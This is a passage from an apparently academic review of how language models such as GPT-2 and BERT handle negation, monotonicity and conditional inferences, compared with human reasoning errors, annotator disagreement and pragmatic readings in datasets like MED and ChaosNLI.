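Copying internal states from the affirmative version into the negated one had the largest effects at a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Switching these heads off raised the score, while switching off random heads made little difference.

Whether this made GPT-2 better or worse at negation depends on how we read the score. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure. But suppose the openings are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", and the target is "Paris". A model that understood "not" would make "Paris" less likely after the second opening than after the first, which gives a positive score. On that reading, the 100% failure rate they report for sentences about capitals would be a 100% success rate.

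The "rescue" test is also misleadingly named. It inserted the heads' states from the affirmative sentence, so it couldn't restore the model's normal processing of the negated one, and the score moved further from its starting value. On xNot360, a separate set of negated sentences, switching off the heads had a tiny effect in the opposite direction, from 0.762 to 0.755. The heads evidently influence how GPT-2 responds to negated sentences like those in the main dataset, but the study doesn't establish that they reverse meaning, and it didn't test entailment.

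### How much a circuit explains

A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. They checked whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and whether switching off a task's circuit harms that task more than switching off another task's circuit does.

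The answers depended on the size of the parts. The table gives results for one of their two methods of finding circuits.

| Parts of the circuit | Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs across the task | Extra accuracy lost from switching off the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole blocks of neurons | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

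The circuits made of large parts were consistent but not specific to a task. Switching off the circuit for one task reduced performance on the other tasks about as much as on that one, probably because the circuits shared many blocks that the model needs for almost everything. The circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to another. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than those that one method found for two different tasks.

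None of the six tasks was natural language inference, but the same checks would strengthen claims about negation and syllogisms. Al Mofael and colleagues compared the attention heads they identified with random ones, which shows that these heads matter more than most. They didn't test whether switching the heads off also disrupts how GPT-2 handles sentences unrelated to negation. If it does, the heads may just help GPT-2 predict the next word in general.

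## Human errors and disputed answers

People make mistakes with downward inferences too, and competent speakers sometimes reject the answer a test scores as correct. If people fail the same items as models for the same reasons, a model's failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the rule. If many of the answers are disputable, the test may be flawed.

### Arguments with two quantifiers

The closest human counterpart to a monotonicity test is an experiment that Geurts and van der Slik published in 2005. Sippel and Szymanik (2018), in *Monotonicity and the Complexity of Reasoning with Quantifiers*, describe the design. Participants judged whether arguments of this form were valid:

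- Most As played against more than n Bs.
- All Bs were Cs.
- Therefore, most As played against more than n Cs.

The letters stood for groups of people. The first quantifier was "every", "most", "some", "at least", "at most" or "no", and the second was "more than" or "fewer than". In half the possible arguments the middle sentence was "All Cs were Bs" instead. The middle sentence supplied the word relation, so participants needed no knowledge of vocabulary. The table gives their accuracy on the valid arguments. Only the second argument position of the first quantifier matters here, so "every" counts as upward.

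| First quantifier | Second quantifier | Direction for the replaced noun | Accuracy on valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| upward | "more than" (upward) | upward | at least 96%, every 91%, most 91%, some 87% |
| upward | "fewer than" (downward) | downward | every 71%, most 62%, some 60%, at least 53% |
| downward | "more than" (upward) | downward | no 53%, at most 38% |
| downward | "fewer than" (downward) | upward | no 73%, at most 36% |

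Accuracy averaged 91% when both quantifiers were upward and 56% when at least one was downward. Arguments with two downward quantifiers weren't easy, even though the two cancel out. BERT did well on MED's items of this kind, probably because it was ignoring the operators, but did worse after training on HELP.

Accuracy on valid arguments alone could reflect a general willingness to say "valid". *The effect of quantifier entailment on sentence verification*, a bachelor's thesis by De Lange, gives broader averages for the same experiment. Accuracy was 79.75% when all quantifiers were upward and 61.40% when at least one was downward. If these averages cover all 24 possible arguments, half of them valid, participants wrongly accepted about 32% of the invalid arguments with only upward quantifiers. By the same calculation, they accepted about 33% of the invalid arguments with a downward quantifier,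 compared with 56% of the valid ones, which is better than guessing but well short of mastery.

These figures also allow a rough test of whether people ignored the quantifiers. Someone who ignored them would accept valid arguments with one downward quantifier as often as the matching invalid arguments with two upward ones, since the middle sentence is the same. But people accepted 56% of those valid arguments and only about 32% of the invalid ones. Someone who ignored the quantifiers would also accept about 91% of the arguments with two downward quantifiers, but the actual figures were 73% and 36%. So the participants evidently responded to the quantifiers, though not reliably.

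Sippel and Szymanik explain the errors by the difficulty of the reasoning. In their model, each argument starts with 100 points and loses some for a downward quantifier, for two quantifiers with different directions, and for a first quantifier that reverses the second. The remaining points are the predicted percentage correct, and they correlate at 0.94 with the twelve scores in the table. A similar model of 24 valid syllogisms had a correlation of 0.96. They acknowledge that their choice of penalties may seem post hoc, but the pattern fits unreliable reasoning, which should produce more errors when the steps are harder.

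The averages could still hide differences between people. An average score of 60% might mean that everyone applied the rule 60% of the time, or that some participants followed the rule and others used a shortcut.

### The cost of understanding downward quantifiers

Some of the difficulty arises before anyone draws an inference. In verification experiments, people read a sentence and decide whether it is true of a picture or situation. *Representational complexity and pragmatics cause the monotonicity effect* (Schlotterbeck, Ramotowska and van Maanen, 2020) compared "more than half" with "fewer than half" and found the downward phrase harder. It attributes the added difficulty partly to a more complex mental representation and partly to pragmatics, the way people interpret what a speaker intends.

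Negative wording is another possible cause. Agmon, Loewenstein and Grodzinsky, in *Measuring the cognitive cost of downward monotonicity by controlling for negative polarity*, point out that "few" and "small" are each the negative member of a pair, but only "few" also reverses entailment. People may therefore respond slowly to "few" because it is negative, not because it reverses entailment.

*The Domains of Monotonicity Processing* describes two verification experiments on sentences with one or two downward operators. Errors and response times depended on how often the direction reversed within the relevant part of the sentence, not on the number of downward operators. This suggests that people work out a combined direction rather than just slowing down at each negative word. BERT, by contrast, seems to have learned from HELP to reverse the direction once, regardless of the number of operators.

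The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. De Lange analysed 30 people's judgments of sentences about toy pirates and policemen and found no significant difference in accuracy or speed. But the study was a weak test because it counted "all" as downward and "only" as upward, which is correct for the noun after each word but not for the verb phrase.

Knowing where a word like "ever" belongs doesn't seem to help people reason, even though such words occur almost only in downward contexts. In *The effect of negative polarity items on inference verification*, Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree had people read sentences such as "Almost no campers have ever had a sunburn or caught a cold" and judge whether almost no campers had caught a cold. If readers used "ever" as a sign of a downward context, it should have made the inference easier. In three experiments it did not, and "ever" and "any" significantly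 slowed reading at the point of the inference. RoBERTa similarly learned to classify contexts as upward or downward without using the classification to judge entailment.

People's judgments of monotonicity can also differ from formal monotonicity. Icard and Moss mention a 2011 study by Chemla and colleagues, which suggests that these judgments may predict where speakers accept words like "any" better than formal monotonicity does.

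### Believable conclusions

People show content effects too. They tend to accept invalid syllogisms when they believe the conclusion and reject valid ones when they don't. Sippel and Szymanik cite a human success rate of only 5% on the Wason selection task, judged by propositional logic, though people, like models, do better with familiar rules. But believability can't explain the errors on arguments with two quantifiers, because those arguments were about arbitrary groups.

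### How often people agreed with MED's labels

Yanaka and colleagues kept a crowdsourced pair in MED only if three workers all chose the label that the monotonicity rule gave. The workers could answer "entailment", "non-entailment" or "unnatural". These are the counts for all the candidate pairs, with percentages calculated from the counts.

| Workers who chose the computed label | Upward pairs | Downward pairs | All pairs |
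|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,069 (15%) | 2,285 (28%) | 3,354 (22%) |
| Two | 1,814 (25%) | 2,301 (28%) | 4,115 (27%) |
| One | 2,295 (32%) | 1,915 (23%) | 4,210 (27%) |
| None | 1,998 (28%) | 1,652 (20%) | 3,650 (24%) |

All three workers agreed with the rule on 3,354 of the 15,339 candidates, and none did on almost a quarter. (The counts in the table add up to ten fewer than that total.) Some candidates were nonsense, such as "Tom doesn't live in yes", so not every mismatch was a mistake in logic. The counts don't separate workers who called a pair unnatural from those who chose the opposite label.

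Workers agreed with the rule more often on downward pairs, but not necessarily because they found them easier. Every candidate hypothesis was more specific than its premise, so every upward pair was a non-entailment and every downward pair was an entailment. Workers who leaned towards "entailment" would agree with the rule more often on downward pairs whether or not they understood the operator.

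The selection makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, because a formal rule and three workers all support them. Disputed answers therefore can't explain BERT's low score on the downward items. But the selection doesn't show that people generally follow the rule, because pairs were removed, not relabeled, if all three workers disagreed with the computed label. Nonsensical pairs were removed too.

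The workers also didn't check every item in the final set. Its crowdsourced part includes 323 upward entailments and 979 downward non-entailments, which almost certainly come from pairs that the researchers reversed after the check. Another 1,314 items came from linguistics publications and older test sets.

It would be a mistake to use the workers' agreement as a human score, because on the selected pairs it is 100% by design. A fourth worker would probably do worse, and the counts allow an estimate of how much worse. Suppose that each pair has its own probability of receiving the computed label from a worker, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The curve that matches the average and spread of the workers' answers has parameters of about 1.29 and 1.34. It predicts unanimous agreement with the rule on 22% of the candidates, which is what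 happened. On the pairs that passed, it predicts that a fourth worker would choose the computed label with probability

(1.29 + 3) / (1.29 + 1.34 + 3) ≈ 76%.

This assumes that all workers are equally able, and it applies only to crowd workers given the same three choices. More careful annotators can do much better. People in Basmov and colleagues' study averaged about 98%, although that figure covers several kinds of inference and the MED items included had already passed the selection. A model that scores 80% on MED could therefore be better than a typical crowd worker but still much worse than a careful reader.

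### Disagreement in ordinary NLI data

MED excludes most disagreement, but ordinary NLI datasets contain a good deal of it. Choi reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that disagreement about inferences persists when researchers add more annotators, and that it isn't just noise around one true label. If it were, more judgments would make the right answer clearer.

Choi used 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 judgments per item, to examine whether monotonicity operators contribute to this disagreement. A program sorted the hypotheses into those with only upward contexts and those with at least one downward or non-monotone operator. Choi measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone chooses the same label and highest when the three labels are equally common.

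Disagreement was somewhat greater for hypotheses with such operators. Ignoring ties, a random upward item would have less disagreement than a random item from the other group in about 64% of comparisons (Cliff's δ = −0.284). But the operator classes explained only 3% to 4% of the variation between items, and the program's mistakes could account for much of the difference. About one in nine hypotheses that it classed as non-upward contained none of the operators on its list.

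The reasons for disagreement also looked similar in both groups. In a subset of items with written explanations, at least one explanation mentioned a logical conflict for 21% of the upward items and 23% of the others. That gap should have been larger if people were disagreeing about the direction of inference.

The result didn't hold in a broader sample. ChaosNLI includes only SNLI and MultiNLI items on which just three of the five original annotators had agreed. *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi's follow-up study, used almost all the items in the two datasets' development sets. Choi had recorded a prediction beforehand, in a personal repository, that annotators would agree less on hypotheses with non-upward operators. All seven comparisons went slightly the other way, and the largest δ was 0.059, below the 0.10 that Choi had set as the smallest effect of interest.

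Neither study measures how well people agree on monotonicity inferences. A hypothesis can contain "not" without the answer depending on a word replacement, and such replacements are rare in SNLI and MultiNLI. But the studies are evidence against the idea that the answers for sentences with these operators are always matters of opinion.

Semanticists still dispute the monotonicity of a few operators. When Choi classified 200 hypotheses by hand and compared the results with the program's, about 10 of the 25 disagreements involved these operators. Choi had also marked "only" inconsistently, as downward four times and upward three times.

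### Valid inferences that sound wrong

The inference "I saw a dog, so I saw a dog or a cat" is valid because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is. It sounds odd because listeners expect speakers to be as informative as they can. Saying "I saw a dog or a cat" misleadingly suggests that the speaker doesn't know which it was, even though the speaker has just said it was a dog.

This matters for monotonicity tests because MED labels "Every man sang" as entailing "Every man sang or danced." The example comes from a linguistics publication, so the crowd workers never judged it.

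Expectations about informativeness can strongly affect people's answers. Sippel and Szymanik cite work by Katsos, Cummins and colleagues in which adults rejected 84% of statements that were true but less informative than they could have been. People show a similar preference in the syllogism data. Given "All P are M" and "No S are M", 88% concluded "No S are P" and only 1% concluded "Some S are not P". The weaker conclusion also follows if there are any Ss, but people have little reason to offer it when a stronger one is available, so it would be unfair to count its absence as a logical error.

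Downward inferences can have the same problem. "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran", but a speaker who mentions small dogs may seem to imply that some larger ones ran. A model that judged what speakers normally imply might therefore reject the conclusion. This could excuse a model for rejecting some valid inferences, but not for inferring "No dogs ran" from "No small dogs ran", which is wrong on either reading. BERT got almost all of MoNLI's negated items wrong, so it must have accepted nearly all the invalid inferences as well as rejecting the valid ones.

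Reasoning models may instead depart from everyday judgment by following formal rules too closely. For *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 problems in ten patterns to distinguish formal validity from everyday acceptability.

| Example | Formally valid? | Acceptable in everyday reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| You must tell the truth. Therefore, you must tell the truth or lie. | yes | no |
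| Two plus two isn't five. So if it is five, a blue car is parked outside. | yes | no |
| You may have cake or fruit. Therefore, you may have cake. | no | yes |
| It is raining. Therefore, it is raining and it is cold. | no | no |

The example about truth and lies is an upward inference with "or", like the one about the dog and the cat, but "You must tell the truth or lie" seems to leave you a choice.

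The four open-weight reasoning models were almost perfect on arguments that were acceptable by both formal and everyday standards. When the standards conflicted, the models tended to follow the formal one. On problems like the one about the blue car, they gave the everyday answer close to 0% of the time. Models without special reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgment when asked to write out their steps.

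Instructing models to use everyday standards helped only partly. Ozeki and colleagues scored each model by subtracting the share of answers that matched the everyday label from the share that matched the formal one, so −1 would mean complete agreement with the everyday labels. After these instructions, no model scored much below −0.65, and the two gpt-oss models stayed near zero. The researchers supplied the everyday labels themselves, so the study compares models with experts' expectations rather than measured human answers.

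An everyday reading of the question is unlikely to explain why these reasoning models fail a test of strict entailment. It could still explain failures by models without reasoning training, and by older models trained on SNLI, which used looser instructions.

### Conditionals in people and models

In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave the same conditionals to 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one problem, the lawn has not been mowed and Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". The question is whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. Logically, either answer is possible, since he might have been paid for something else. But more than 88% of people's answers were "no", because people took "if" to mean "if and only if".

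Other conditionals call for a different reading. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" normally implies that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. Given that John was not hungry, people answered 57% of the time that there was pizza in the oven.

Most models applied one reading to both kinds of sentence. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, closely followed the logical definition of "if". Eight, including Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2, read every conditional as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97% of problems like the lawn problem but only 17% of those like the pizza problem. The researchers tested the models in late 2025, so the results don't cover newer models.

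The study counted the pragmatic reading as correct, which puts a strictly logical model at a disadvantage. People were also divided about the pizza, as the 57% figure shows. A low score here is therefore not evidence of poor logic, and the models' consistent answers seem to reflect a fixed interpretation more than unreliable reasoning.

The right answer on a monotonicity test can depend on how one reads the sentence. MED includes an inference from "If it is fine tomorrow, we'll go on a picnic" to the same sentence with "fine tomorrow in the field". The inference is valid on the logical reading, where the "if" clause is downward monotone. If "if" means "if and only if", the clause is neither upward nor downward monotone and the inference fails. That reading might explain some of BERT's errors on conditionals, but not similar errors with "not" and "few".

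### Whether human-like errors excuse models

The argument for judging people and models by the same standard is partly right. If careful people often fail an item, a model's failure on it is weak evidence of a defect peculiar to models. But an invalid inference is still invalid even if people often accept it, and the model may have failed for a different reason than people do.

People and models often show different error patterns, even when both do worse on downward inferences. In Geurts and van der Slik's experiment, one downward quantifier lowered people's accuracy on valid arguments to between 38% and 71%. BERT scored 2.2% on MoNLI's negated items, answering almost as if the "not" weren't there. The tasks were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the fact that people also make errors can't explain mistakes as consistent as BERT's.

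Even if people and models find nearly the same problems difficult, the causes could differ. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite a 2026 experiment in which adults learning an invented quantifier, like neural networks in earlier studies, found monotone meanings easier than non-monotone ones. They argue that ease of learning is largely a property of the meanings themselves. If so, people and models could struggle with the same quantifiers even if they use different procedures. Content effects could also have different causes, with a person doubting a premise and a model having memorized a sentence.

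A better comparison would test what corrects the errors. People can often correct a mistake once someone explains the rule or gives a counterexample. For example, someone who thinks that "No puppies ran" entails "No dogs ran" can see the error by imagining that only an adult dog ran. If a model also corrects its mistake after an explanation, and then handles new nouns and operators correctly, the comparison with human error is reasonable. If it corrects only the example it was shown, or agrees with the explanation and repeats the mistake, the resemblance is superficial. For a fair comparison, people and models would need the same instructions and items, including the items on which the first annotators disagreed.
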